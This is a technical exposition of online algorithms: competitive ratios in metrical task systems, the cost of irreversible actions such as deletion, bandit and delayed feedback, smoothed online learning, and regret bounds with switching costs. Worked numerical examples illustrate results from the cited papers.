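The distances are positive, finite and the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct move. The choice of $s_t$ may depend on $c_1,\dots,c_t$ but on nothing later. The guarantees below do not hold as stated if the agent must choose $s_t$ before seeing $c_t$. An agent that moves a job between servers fits the model if each server's owner posts the day's price before the agent chooses.

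The ski rental rule extends to two states. The agent stays in a state until the cost it has accumulated there equals the cost of moving, then moves and starts counting again. If a move costs 3, the agent incurs 3 in the first state, 3 to move, 3 in the second state and 3 to return, for a total of 12 per cycle. During that cycle, a planner either moves at least once, at a cost of 3, or stays in one state and incurs the same 3 that the agent incurred there. The rule is therefore 4-competitive.

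Borodin and colleagues prove that the best ratio for a deterministic agent, one that makes no random choices, is exactly $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. The distances between states don't affect this ratio. For two states it is 3, a little better than the simple rule achieves.

Their proof that no deterministic agent can do better uses an adversary they call the cruel taskmaster. In every round, the taskmaster assigns a tiny cost to the agent's present state and none to the others, so the agent keeps incurring costs whether it stays or moves. Let $b(s)$ be the lowest total cost at which a planner could have completed the rounds so far and ended in state $s$. The proof adds up these values, counting the agent's present state once and every other state twice, which makes $2n-1$ terms.

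While the agent stays where it is, only the term for its own state can rise, and it rises by no more than the cost the agent incurs. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the counts change and the sum goes up by $b(s)-b(s')$. This is at most the distance between the two states, because a planner in $s'$ could move to $s$. So the sum rises by at most the agent's cost, apart from a term that shrinks as the charges get smaller. The smallest of the $2n-1$ terms is at most their average, so some planner has incurred at most about $1/(2n-1)$ of the agent's cost.

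The taskmaster keeps its charges small so that the agent learns less from each one before deciding whether to move. If a state is about to cost 9 in a single round, the agent sees the full 9 and can compare it with the cost of leaving. If the same 9 comes as nine charges of 1, the agent sees only the first before it decides, and cannot know that eight more will follow. Seeing each cost in advance therefore helps less when harm builds up gradually.

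For an agent with 100 states, a ratio of $2n-1$ is 199, which is too high to be a very useful guarantee. Borodin and colleagues call it unduly pessimistic because their model allows any costs, whereas costs in real problems usually follow a pattern. One example they give is searching through a list, where earlier work had achieved a ratio of 2. *Improved Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Parametrized Metrical Service Systems* (2026) also notes that many problems of this type have much lower ratios than the general model.

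### How random moves lower the ratio

The taskmaster needs to know where the agent is. When all distances equal 1, Borodin and colleagues show that an agent can use random moves to bring the ratio down to at most $2H_n$, where

$$H_n=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n.$$

This grows only as fast as the logarithm of $n$. For 1,000 states, $2H_n$ is about 15, while the deterministic ratio is 1,999.

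Their algorithm works in phases. A state is saturated once an agent that had stayed there since the start of the phase would have incurred a total cost of 1. The agent stays in its state until that state is saturated, then jumps to a random unsaturated one. When every state is saturated, the phase ends and the agent starts the next one in a state picked at random from all $n$.

Take three states, A, B and C, and suppose that the costs fall on A until it is saturated, then on B, then on C. The agent is in A at the start with probability 1/3, and in that case it has to jump. When B becomes saturated, the agent is equally likely to be in B or C, so it jumps with probability 1/2. It must be in C at the end, and may have to move once more to start the next phase. The average number of moves is therefore at most

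$$\tfrac13+\tfrac12+1=\tfrac{11}{6}.$$

Each move costs 1, and the agent incurs a cost of at most 1 in each state before leaving it, so a phase costs at most 11/3 on average. A planner incurs at least 1 per phase, because it either moves or stays in a state that becomes saturated. If the agent had visited the three states in a fixed order, the adversary could have imposed costs on each state while the agent was there, and the agent would have incurred 3 in the states and 3 for moves.

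The same reasoning works for any number of states and any order of saturation. With $k$ states unsaturated, the agent is in the next one to saturate with probability $1/k$, and adding these probabilities gives $H_n$. Borodin and colleagues also show that no randomised agent can have a ratio below $H_n$, so their algorithm is within a factor of 2 of the best possible. Good advice can lower the ratio further. In a random share $\alpha$ of the rounds, Emek and colleagues replace the algorithm's random choice with advice from someone who knows the future. For any number of states, the ratio is then at most $2/\alpha+2$, which is 6 if advice arrives in half the rounds.

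Randomising protects the agent only from an adversary who cannot see the result. An adversary who sees where the agent has moved can keep imposing costs there, as the taskmaster does. Spreading the work over many units avoids this weakness. Cosson and Massoulié (2024), in *Barely Random Algorithms and Collective Metrical Task Systems*, show that a team of $n^2$ agents that share their costs equally can match the best randomised ratio to within a factor of 2, even if the adversary sees every position. In their example, the parts of a computer switch separately between on, sleep and off. The team does not rely on chance because its cost is an actual average over its members, but a single agent with a single volume has no such average.

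### Unequal distances

When the distances differ, the ratio for randomised agents depends on the pattern of distances. *Metrical task systems on trees via mirror descent and unfair gluing* (Bubeck, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm whose ratio is at most a fixed multiple of $(\log n)^2$ for any set of distances. If the states form nested groups that are sufficiently far apart at each level, the ratio is at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$.

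Researchers had long conjectured that the best achievable ratio is of order $\log n$ for every set of distances. *The Randomized k-Server Conjecture Is False!* (Bubeck, Coester and Rabani, 2022) disproves this by constructing sets of states in which every agent's ratio is at least of order $(\log n)^2$. It also shows that the ratio is at least of order $\log n$ for every set of distances. Together, the two papers settle how fast the ratio grows in the worst case.

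The construction makes the agent commit too early. The agent has to take one of two routes that soon lie far apart. The adversary then repeatedly picks a route at random and forces anyone on it to take a step forward and incur the cost. By the end, one route has by chance had the lower total cost, and the adversary forces everyone onto it. The planner took that route from the start, but the agent had to choose before the random picks began, and crossing over later saves nothing. Bubeck, Coester and Rabani nest copies of this construction so that the agent faces the same problem at every scale.

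### Moves that cannot be reversed

All these results assume finite distances that are the same in both directions, and deletion breaks that assumption.

When there are only two states, a finite difference in cost between the two directions does little harm. Suppose that deleting the volume costs 1 and having a specialist firm recover it costs 99. The round trip costs 100, the same as if each move cost 50, so the agent can apply the two-state rule with a distance of 50. It pays 50 in storage before deleting for 1, then pays up to 50 for being without the data before recovering it for 99, a total of 200 per cycle. A planner who keeps the volume throughout pays 50, so the ratio is still 4.

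If the price of recovery rises to 999,999, the ratio remains 4, but the agent has to pay 500,000 in storage before its first deletion. The constant $\kappa$ grows in the same proportion. This guarantee is almost useless to an agent that will delete only one volume.

If recovery is impossible, nothing can be guaranteed. Suppose the adversary charges 1 a day for keeping the volume. If the agent never deletes it, the agent's cost grows without limit, while a planner who deleted it on the first day has a total cost of 1. If the agent does delete it, the adversary switches to charging 1 a day for being without the data and nothing for having it. The agent's cost again grows without limit, while the cost to a planner who kept the volume is only the storage charges up to that day. The agent still sees each charge before it moves, but after the deletion it can no longer avoid them.

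Choosing the day at random does not help. If there is some chance the agent never deletes the volume, the adversary charges for storage forever. Otherwise, there is a day by which the agent has deleted it with probability at least one half, and the adversary changes the charges on that day.

With three or more states, even finite differences between the cost of a move and the cost of its reverse weaken what researchers can prove. Suppose that moving from A to B, B to C or C to A costs 1, and each reverse move costs 2. A trip around the circle then costs 3 one way and 6 the other. Borodin and colleagues multiply their ratio by the largest such imbalance, here 2, so the guaranteed ratio for three states rises from 5 to 10. For $n$ states, it can be as high as $(n-1)(2n-1)$. They suspected that a ratio proportional to $n$ is always possible, but did not prove it.

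An irreversible move does not always rule out a finite ratio. The skier cannot return the skis but still has a ratio below 2, because skis cost nothing more once bought. Deletion is worse because the agent may keep incurring losses in a state it cannot leave. If those later losses are limited, a finite ratio is possible.

Suppose that storage costs 1 a day, deleting the volume takes work worth 10, and the company may afterwards lose 1,000, once, if it turns out to need the data. An agent that deletes after paying $R$ in storage has two outcomes to fear. If nobody needs the data, the agent has paid $R+10$ and a planner who deleted at once has paid 10. If the company does need it, the agent's cost is $R+1{,}010$ and a planner who kept the volume has paid $R$. The larger of the two ratios is lowest when they are equal:

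$$\frac{R+10}{10}=\frac{R+1{,}010}{R}.$$

This gives $R^2=10{,}100$, so the agent should delete after about 100 days, which gives a ratio of about 11. For a deletion cost of $c$ and a possible loss of $L$, the best ratio is $1+\sqrt{1+L/c}$. When $L$ is zero, the ratio is 2, which is the continuous-time ski rental result.

Those 100 days of storage improve the ratio but don't make the deletion safer, because the agent learns nothing about the volume in that time and can still lose 1,000. The ratio improves only because a planner who kept the volume would also have paid more by then. An agent that cares about the loss itself would do better to spend the time checking whether the volume is live, but this model does not include that option.

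## What is lost when costs are seen only after the action?

An agent that sees costs only after it acts cannot rely on the competitive ratios for metrical task systems. Two small calculations illustrate how much it loses. Neither is a published theorem, though the first is close to one.

### When the charge comes after the move

Suppose the storage agent can connect or disconnect the volume at a cost of 1 each time. Every day a coin toss decides whether a service will need the volume connected or a maintenance job will need it disconnected. The company loses $M$ if the volume is in the wrong state.

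An agent that must choose before the toss is wrong half the time, so it loses at least $M/2$ a day on average. Past tosses tell it nothing about the next one, and choosing at random does not help. A planner who knows every toss is always in the right state and has to move only when a toss differs from the one before. That happens on half the days, so the planner pays at most 1/2 a day. Over $T$ days,

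$$\frac{\text{agent's cost}}{\text{planner's cost}}\ge\frac{MT/2}{T/2}=M.$$

If a wrong state costs 1,000 times as much as a move, the ratio is at least 1,000. The constant $\kappa$ in the definition of the ratio makes no difference, because both totals keep growing. An agent that sees each toss first can move when it needs to, and if $M$ is at least 2, its total cost equals the planner's. Over all possible sequences of charges, the best deterministic ratio for such an agent with two states is 3, however large the charges are.

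Andrew and colleagues prove a similar bound for an agent that may pick any point on a line from 0 to 1. Their adversary puts the high charge at whichever end the agent is nearer to on average. The agent can do no better than stay in the middle and pay half the high charge every round, while a planner pays at most 1 to move, so the ratio is at least half the high charge. Since a metrical task system sets no upper limit on charges, no agent can guarantee any finite ratio without seeing them first, as Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, point out. (MTS stands for metrical task system.)

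If no charge can exceed $M$, the agent can limit its loss by taking a rule designed for visible charges and following it one round late. Whenever the rule moves to escape a charge, the late agent incurs that charge first, which adds at most $M$ for each move. The rule's total already includes 1 for each move, so the late agent's total is at most $M+1$ times the rule's. With the best deterministic rule for two states, the ratio is at most $3(M+1)$. For $M=1{,}000$, the best achievable ratio is therefore between 1,000 and 3,003.

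Longer delays make this worse in proportion. Suppose each toss now fixes the company's needs for $k$ days, and the agent learns of a day's loss only after $k$ days have passed. The agent then loses $kM/2$ on average, while the planner still loses at most 1/2 per toss, so the ratio is at least $kM$. If the billing program loses 10 a day while the volume is offline and nobody notices for 30 days, this bound is 300. Halving the delay lowers the bound as much as halving the daily damage, so an earlier alarm can be as valuable as a smaller loss. But that holds only because the agent can reconnect the volume; after a deletion, an alarm may come too late to prevent anything.

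### When the agent sees only its own charge

An agent may also learn too little even after the round is over. Suppose it runs a job on one of $n$ servers, and moving to any other server costs 1. After each software release, one server, chosen uniformly at random, runs the job without errors. Running it on any other server costs 1 per round. Each release lasts at least $2n$ rounds, so finding the good server is worthwhile.

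With bandit feedback, the agent has to try the servers one at a time. If the good server is the $k$th one it tries, it has already paid for $k-1$ bad rounds and $k-1$ moves. Every $k$ from 1 to $n$ is equally likely, so the average cost is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}2(k-1)=n-1.$$

With full information, the agent learns after one round which server is good. It pays 1 for the bad round and 1 for the move, unless it was on the good server already, so its average is $2(n-1)/n$. The planner pays only for the move, an average of $(n-1)/n$. With 100 servers, the results are:

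| What the agent sees | Average cost per release | Ratio to the planner's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every server's charge, before moving | 0.99 | 1 |
| Every server's charge, after the round | 1.98 | 2 |
| Only its own charge, after the round | 99 | 100 |

Most of the loss here comes from incomplete reports rather than late ones. A system that reported errors on all 100 servers would reduce the agent's loss by about 97 per release, even if every report came one round late.

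Bandit feedback also removes most of the benefit of moving at random. For 100 states at equal distances, the randomised algorithm of Borodin and colleagues has a ratio of at most about 10 when the agent sees all charges before it acts. If no charge exceeds the cost of a move, following it one round late at most doubles the ratio, to about 21. An agent that sees only its own charge has a ratio of at least 100 in the server example, however it randomises, because the good server is itself chosen at random.

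Recording more can sometimes turn bandit feedback into full information. For the storage agent, a log of every read from the volume would show much of the harm deletion would have done, since each read comes from a program that would have found the data missing.

### Known and hidden costs in smoothed online learning

Smoothed online learning is the study of agents that choose a point from a range in each round and incur a cost for the round and another for the distance they moved. A data centre faces this problem when it decides how many servers to keep running, because demand changes and switching servers on and off has a cost.

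The field's two kinds of guarantee, bounds on the competitive ratio and bounds on regret, usually rest on different assumptions about when the agent learns the cost. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows each round's cost before acting when it bounds the competitive ratio, but not when it bounds regret.

For known costs, the ratio depends on how steeply the cost rises away from the best point. If $f_t(x)$ is the cost of point $x$ in round $t$ and $v_t$ is the cheapest point, the cost is $\alpha$-polyhedral when

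$$f_t(x)-f_t(v_t)\ge\alpha\,\lVert x-v_t\rVert$$

for every $x$, where the double bars measure distance. With $\alpha=2$, a point 3 units from the best one costs at least 6 more. The simplest rule is to go straight to $v_t$ in every round and ignore the cost of moving. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this rule has a ratio of at most

$$\max\left(1,\frac2\alpha\right).$$

Earlier researchers had proved a bound of $3+8/\alpha$ for a more complicated method and $1+2/\alpha$ for this one. With $\alpha=0.5$, those bounds are 19 and 5, and the new bound is 4.

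The proof compares the agent's route with the planner's. Let $u_t$ be the planner's point in round $t$. The agent's move from $v_{t-1}$ to $v_t$ is no longer than a detour through the planner's two points:

$$\lVert v_t-v_{t-1}\rVert\le\lVert v_t-u_t\rVert+\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert+\lVert u_{t-1}-v_{t-1}\rVert.$$

Over all rounds, the agent moves at most as far as the planner plus twice the sum of the gaps between them. Each unit of gap therefore adds at most 2 to the agent's cost. It also adds at least $\alpha$ to the planner's cost for that round, because it puts the planner one unit farther from the best point. If $\alpha$ is 2 or more, the agent's total cost is no higher than the planner's. Otherwise, it is at most $2/\alpha$ times as high.

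An expanded version of the paper, also titled *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), shows that the agent cannot improve its ratio by giving a fixed weight to moving. If the weight is below $\alpha$, the agent makes the same moves as before. If the weight is above $\alpha$, the agent may never find a move worthwhile and keep incurring a small charge forever, so its ratio has no upper limit. For $\alpha\ge1$, no deterministic agent can achieve a ratio below $\max(1,2/\alpha)$. The best ratio for smaller $\alpha$ is unknown.

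Steep costs help an agent that sees them before it acts, but hurt one that sees them only afterward. In the coin-toss example, the wrong state costs $M$ more than the right one, and the two are a distance of 1 apart, so $\alpha=M$. If the agent sees the toss before choosing, a large $M$ makes the right state clearly the better choice, and the ratio falls to 1 once $M$ reaches 2. If the agent has to choose before the toss, the ratio is at least $M$, so it grows without limit as $M$ increases.

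For hidden costs, researchers instead bound regret against a reference that may move. The bound depends on the path length $P_T$, the total distance the reference moves over $T$ rounds. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues give a method whose total cost, including its moves, exceeds that of any reference by at most a fixed multiple of

$$\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}.$$

The method runs several copies of gradient descent, each with a different step size. Gradient descent takes small steps in the direction that lowers the latest cost. The agent takes a weighted average of the copies' positions and shifts weight towards copies with lower total costs, including the cost of their own moves. Including the cost of moving is the only change from an earlier method, which ignored it.

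Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the fixed multiple is 1. If the reference never moves, regret is at most 100, or 0.01 a round. If it moves a total distance of 99, regret is at most 1,000. If it moves a distance of 1 in half the rounds, as the planner does in the coin-toss example, the bound is about 7,070, or 0.7 a round, and running for longer does not reduce this per-round figure. The guarantee is useful where the best choice changes slowly or rarely, which is when past costs help predict future ones.

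Zhang and colleagues also prove that an agent that sees each cost before acting cannot improve on this rate in the worst case. However, seeing costs first removes the need to limit them. When costs are hidden, the proof requires a cap on how steeply they can rise, and the bound grows with that cap. Both versions also assume a bounded range of choices, which *Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Smoothed Online Quadratic Optimization* (2023) describes as a strong assumption. Within a bounded range, the agent can move between any two points at a limited cost, so these guarantees do not apply to a deletion that nobody can reverse.

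### Can one agent have both a low ratio and low regret?

A company would like its agent to have both low regret and a low ratio. Andrew and colleagues showed that an agent cannot, in general, have both sublinear regret (regret per round that shrinks towards zero) and a ratio that does not grow with time.

A two-state version of the proof shows the source of the conflict. Suppose states A and B are a distance of 1 apart, and the charge is $M$ in A on odd rounds, $M$ in B on even rounds, and zero otherwise. The usual definition of regret applies each charge to the state the agent was in before seeing it. Staying in either state throughout incurs an average charge of $M/2$ a round, so an agent with sublinear regret must avoid the charge in at least about half the rounds.

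The competitive ratio applies each charge to the state the agent chooses after seeing that charge. Because the charges alternate, a state with no charge in one round had one in the round before. Each time the agent avoids a charge when scored for regret, it therefore incurs one when scored for the ratio. An agent with sublinear regret incurs at least about $M/2$ a round when scored for the ratio, while a planner that moves every round incurs 1. The agent's ratio is thus at least about $M/2$, which exceeds any chosen limit if $M$ is large enough. Even an agent that knew the whole sequence beforehand could not satisfy both measures.

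This proof relies on scoring the same moves under two different timings, so it does not cover the case where both measures use the same timing. If under both measures the agent sees costs only after it acts, the coin-toss example rules out a ratio that holds for charges of every size, whatever the agent's regret.

Published results disagree about whether an algorithm can achieve both a good competitive ratio and low regret when it sees costs before acting under both measures. Andrew and colleagues state that the two goals still conflict. But Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, give a method that achieves both in any metrical task system with finitely many states and costs between 0 and 1. The method combines an algorithm that has a known competitive ratio with others that have low regret. Its cost stays within a constant of the first algorithm's,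 which preserves the ratio. Its regret against the best fixed state, over any stretch of $T$ rounds within a longer run, grows only a little faster than $\sqrt T$.

The disagreement probably comes from a step in the earlier proof, which considers only agents that never beat the best fixed state in any segment of the game. An agent that sees costs before acting can beat that state in some segments, which offsets doing worse in others. Zhang and colleagues support Daniely and Mansour's conclusion with a method for convex costs on a bounded range. Its total cost exceeds that of one chosen algorithm by at most a constant and that of another by at most order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, even if the charges are unbounded.

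Daniely and Mansour apply their result to caching, in which a computer keeps $k$ memory pages in a small, fast store and incurs a loss whenever a program asks for a page that is not there. A single agent can achieve a ratio of $2H_k$ against a planner who foresees every request, which is the best known type of guarantee, and also do nearly as well as the best fixed set of pages over any long enough period. The result suits caching because the agent sees which page the program wants before deciding which one to remove.

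Goel, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Online Balanced Descent*, found another exception, again for an agent that sees costs first. They require costs that curve upwards around the best point at a rate of at least $m$, and they charge for half the square of the distance moved. Their algorithm then has sublinear regret against a reference whose total movement is limited, and a ratio of

$$\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac4m}\right),$$

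which is the lowest possible. This is about 1.6 for $m=1$ and about 10.5 for $m=0.01$. Charging for the square of the distance makes gradual change cheap: a move of 1 costs 0.5 in a single step but only 0.05 in ten equal steps. Deletion has no such small steps, though an agent that moves traffic away from a server a little at a time may come close to the model.

Where the timings differ, an agent can still compromise between ratio and regret. Andrew and colleagues give an algorithm for choices on a line that treats the cost of every move as $\theta$ times its true value, and so moves less. Its ratio is $1+\theta$, and its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $T/\theta$ or $\theta$, whichever is larger. Over 10,000 rounds, $\theta=10$ gives a ratio of 11 and regret of order 1,000, while $\theta=100$ gives a ratio of 101 and regret of order 100. They left open whether a similar compromise is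 possible with bandit feedback.

### Learning which heuristic to follow

An agent often has several methods to choose from, each suited to different conditions. Coşa and Eliáš study a metrical task system in which the agent has $\ell$ such methods, called heuristics, and can consult only one in each round. This limit might arise if each heuristic runs a large prediction model that takes a lot of computation. The agent still sees every state's charge before it moves, but it lacks information about how well each heuristic is doing.

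The agent must query the same heuristic two rounds in a row to learn its cost in the second round, because one query gives only the heuristic's present state, and the cost also includes the move that brought it there. Suppose servers A and B are 3 apart, and a heuristic reports that it is now on B, where this round's charge is 1. Its cost for the round is 1 if it was already on B and 4 if it moved from A. In problems such as caching, every sensible heuristic avoids the charges altogether, so only the moves make one heuristic better than another.

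An older approach to bandit problems divides time into blocks and follows one option, here a heuristic, throughout each block. An adversary can defeat this by making the heuristics change state only at the boundaries between blocks, where the agent never sees the same heuristic on both sides. Coşa and Eliáš therefore have the agent explore at random times. In most rounds, it queries the heuristic it is following and goes to that heuristic's state. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it instead begins querying a randomly chosen heuristic for long enough to learn that heuristic's cost in one round. It then updates the weights it uses to choose which heuristic to follow.

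While exploring, the agent does not adopt the state of the heuristic it is examining, which may be bad. It also cannot see the current state of the heuristic it normally follows, so it picks the state with the lowest sum of today's charge and the distance from that heuristic's last known state. It can do this only because it sees the charges in advance. If a queried heuristic reported a state with an infinite charge, an agent that could not see charges in advance would move to that state.

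Let OPT be the total cost of the best single heuristic. If the number of heuristics, the distances and the time needed for a query are all fixed, the agent's regret against that heuristic is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\,\text{OPT}+\gamma\,\text{OPT}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the weights respond to each observation. The first term is the cost of exploring, and the second is the cost of reacting too strongly. The third is the cost of learning too slowly, which grows if the agent explores rarely or reacts weakly. Setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ to $\text{OPT}^{-1/3}$ makes all three terms equal to $\text{OPT}^{2/3}$, which is the order of the regret.

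If OPT is 1,000,000 and the constant is 1, the regret is 10,000, or 1% of OPT. If OPT is 1,000, the regret is 100, or 10%. The ratio of the agent's cost to the best heuristic's therefore approaches 1 as the costs add up. An agent that could see every heuristic in every round would have regret of order $\sqrt{\text{OPT}}$, or 1,000 in the first case. The difference measures what the agent loses by consulting one heuristic at a time.

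Because the bound depends on OPT and not on the number of rounds, it remains useful when costs are rare. If the best heuristic incurs a total cost of 1,000 over a million rounds, a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ would allow regret of 10,000, ten times that cost. Including a classical algorithm among the heuristics also protects the agent if all the prediction models fail. If that algorithm has a ratio of $\rho$, the agent's ratio over a long run will be at worst close to $\rho$.

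The agent could learn more easily if each heuristic also reported its moving cost. Coşa and Eliáš note that Antoniadis and colleagues assumed this in earlier work, and that an agent can then come within any chosen percentage of the best heuristic's cost. Coşa and Eliáš preferred not to rely on the reported costs being accurate.

They also prove that no agent can do substantially better than $\text{OPT}^{2/3}$ when it queries one heuristic at a time. The proof needed a problem in which seeing the charges first does not help. In their problem, each heuristic has its own region with a centre and two endpoints, and the rounds come in blocks of three. The charges force the agent to a centre in the first round and out to an endpoint in the second. In the third, only one endpoint in each region is free, and a coin toss has decided which. The agent sees the third round's charges before moving, but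 it has already picked an endpoint, and correcting a wrong choice costs 2.

A heuristic's position in the second round is a hint about which endpoint in its region will have zero cost. Some heuristics give better hints than others, and the agent can use a hint only if it is in that heuristic's region. Changing regions adds 1 to the agent's cost. Coşa and Eliáš set the quality of the hints using the cost sequence that Dekel and colleagues built for bandits with switching costs. That sequence is designed so that an agent cannot compare its options without switching many times.

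## How fast can an agent learn when every comparison costs a switch?

An agent with bandit feedback must switch between two actions to compare them. This slows its learning only a little when switching is free, but when every switch carries a penalty, the penalties add to the losses from its mistakes and its regret grows faster.

In the standard setting, an agent chooses among $K$ actions for $T$ rounds. An adversary fixes all the charges before play begins, each between 0 and 1. A switch costs 1, and the reference for regret is the best single action in hindsight. For a fixed number of actions, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee grows at these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms:

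| | Free switching | Switching cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Bandit feedback | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The difference in learning time is larger. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ averages 0.01 a round after 10,000 rounds, while regret of order $T^{2/3}$ takes a million rounds to fall to the same average.

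With full information, an agent can see the charges of other actions without switching to them. Many algorithms give each action a weight that shrinks as its charges add up, then pick an action at random according to the weights. If the agent draws again in every round, it keeps switching between two equally good actions. Sascha Geulen, Berthold Vöcking and Melanie Winkler avoided this in 2010 with a method called the shrinking dartboard. When the agent's current action receives a charge of $\ell$, the agent keeps that action with probability $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and otherwise draws again according to the weights.

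The action's weight shrinks by the same factor, so the agent's chance of playing each action stays proportional to its weight. With $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ and a million rounds, even a loss of 1 leads to a new draw only about 0.1% of the time. The agent therefore switches at most 1,000 times on average.

### Learning in blocks

An agent with bandit feedback can limit its switches by keeping one action for a block of $B$ rounds at a time. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari analysed this approach in 2012. Each block counts as one round of an ordinary bandit problem, which now has $T/B$ rounds and charges of up to $B$. Regret in that problem is of order $B\sqrt{T/B}=\sqrt{TB}$. The agent switches at most once per block, so if a switch costs $c$, its total is of order

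$$\sqrt{TB}+\frac{cT}{B}.$$

Longer blocks make the agent slower to react but save switches. The two terms are equal when $B=c^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, and each is then $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Switching cost | Block length | Number of blocks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 400 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
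| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the agent picks one action and never switches. The guarantee is worthless, because any agent that never switches loses at most 1 a round. A switching cost of order $T$ therefore has the same effect on learning as the infinite switching cost of an irreversible action. Full information lowers regret to order $\sqrt{cT}$, which is about 32,000 for a switching cost of 1,000, but it does not help when the switching cost is a million, because regret is then still a million.

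If the switching cost $c$ stays the same, regret per round falls as the number of rounds $T$ grows. It is of order $(c/T)^{1/3}$, so an agent with 1,000 times the switching cost needs 1,000 times as many rounds to reach the same regret per round.

### Why the agent cannot avoid the switches

To rule out a better method than blocks, researchers look for a sequence of charges that no agent can handle well. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir gave the simplest version of this argument in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), and Dekel and colleagues extended it to charges that stay between 0 and 1.

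Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The charge for A follows a random walk, rising or falling each round by a random amount of typical size 1. The charge for B always differs from A's by a small gap $\varepsilon$, and a coin toss before play decides whether B is better or worse than A throughout.

While the agent stays on one action, it sees only the steps of the walk, which look the same whichever action is better. When it switches from A to B, it sees a change of one random step plus or minus $\varepsilon$. Each switch therefore gives it one measurement of the gap, with noise of size 1.

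To tell $+\varepsilon$ from $-\varepsilon$ through this noise, the agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ readings. If the gap is 0.01, that means about 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to its loss. If the agent makes far fewer, it can do little better than guess. Over a million rounds, it then picks the worse action about half the time and loses about 5,000.

A larger gap would take fewer switches to detect, and a smaller one would do less harm if the agent missed it. The adversary therefore picks the gap at which the loss from switching enough to detect it, $1/\varepsilon^2$, is of the same order as the loss from missing it, $\varepsilon T$. This gives $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ and a loss of order $T^{2/3}$ either way.

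The same reasoning applies to an agent that can switch for free but only a limited number of times. With $S$ switches it cannot detect a gap much smaller than $1/\sqrt S$, so its regret is of order $T/\sqrt S$. Over a million rounds, its regret is about 10,000 with 10,000 switches and about 100,000 with 100 switches. Dekel and colleagues prove this trade-off up to logarithmic factors. Conversely, an adversary can force any bandit algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$ to switch in a large share of the rounds.

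The argument depends on the two charges drifting together. If the noise were independent from round to round, the agent could average A's charges over a long stretch, switch once, and average B's. For such charges, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that on the order of $\log\log T$ switches are enough for regret barely above $\sqrt T$. For a million rounds, $\log\log T$ is less than 3. Comparing two servers is therefore much harder when their loads rise and fall together than when they vary independently, unless the agent can see both at once.

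An ordinary random walk also moves too far. After a million steps of size 1, it is typically about 1,000 from where it started, while the standard setting keeps charges between 0 and 1. Dekel and colleagues solved this by adding each random step to the value from an earlier round, which is not always the previous one. To find that earlier round, they write the current round's number in binary and change its last 1 to a 0. Round 7 is 111 in binary, so its value is the value of round 6 (110) plus a random step. Round 6 builds on round 4 (100), and round 4 builds on the starting value.

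In a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps, so the adversary can keep the charges in range by making the steps small. The drawback for the adversary is that a switch can now reveal more. An agent that switches after round 4 can compare both round 5 and round 6 with round 4, since both build on it. One switch allows at most 20 such comparisons in a million rounds, and this weakens the lower bound by a logarithmic factor, to

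$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{100\log_2T}.$$

### Getting more from each switch

The logarithm left a gap between this lower bound and what blocks achieve. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, closes the gap by improving both bounds. For a fixed number of actions, the best possible regret grows as

$$\left(\frac{T}{\log T}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Simple blocking is therefore not optimal. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the new rate gives about 1,700 where the old one gives 10,000.

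Gan's method still divides time into blocks, but in most blocks the agent plays two candidate actions, switching from one to the other at a random moment. It compares the last charge before the switch with the first one after it, then the average of the last two charges before the switch with the average of the first two after it, then does the same with four, eight and so on. All comparisons have equal weight, so the charges closest to the switch, which enter every comparison, count most. This makes sense because drift shared by both actions has had the least time to affect those charges.

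The agent may also make a short detour to another action after one randomly chosen round in a block, and is more likely to if the charge was high. A high charge is often followed by more high charges, so the detours lower the agent's charges on average. This reduction offsets an error that comes from holding the same action for many rounds. The agent makes at most four switches within a block.

The result is from a recent single-author preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its constants are also so far apart that, for two actions and a million rounds, the best achievable regret could be anywhere between about 11 and 700,000. Dekel and colleagues' lower bound is only about 6 in the same case. These theorems establish how regret grows over very long runs, but they cannot be used to predict how much a particular agent will lose.

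### When one action shows the charge of another

Many agents see the charge of the action they take and of some other actions, but not all. A bank that offers one credit card, for example, learns something about how similar cards would have sold. Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2019), in *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs*, use this example for a model that covers the range from bandit feedback to full information. A feedback graph has a point for each action and an arrow from one action to another if taking the first shows the charge of the second. An action that shows its own charge has an arrow to itself. Under bandit feedback, each action has an arrow only to itself, and under full information, every arrow is present.

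Arora and colleagues give a method whose regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\gamma^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The domination number, $\gamma$, is the smallest number of actions that together reveal every action's loss. With 1,000 actions and bandit feedback, $\gamma$ is 1,000, and the regret over a million rounds is of order 100,000. If one action reveals every loss, $\gamma$ is 1 and the regret is of order 10,000.

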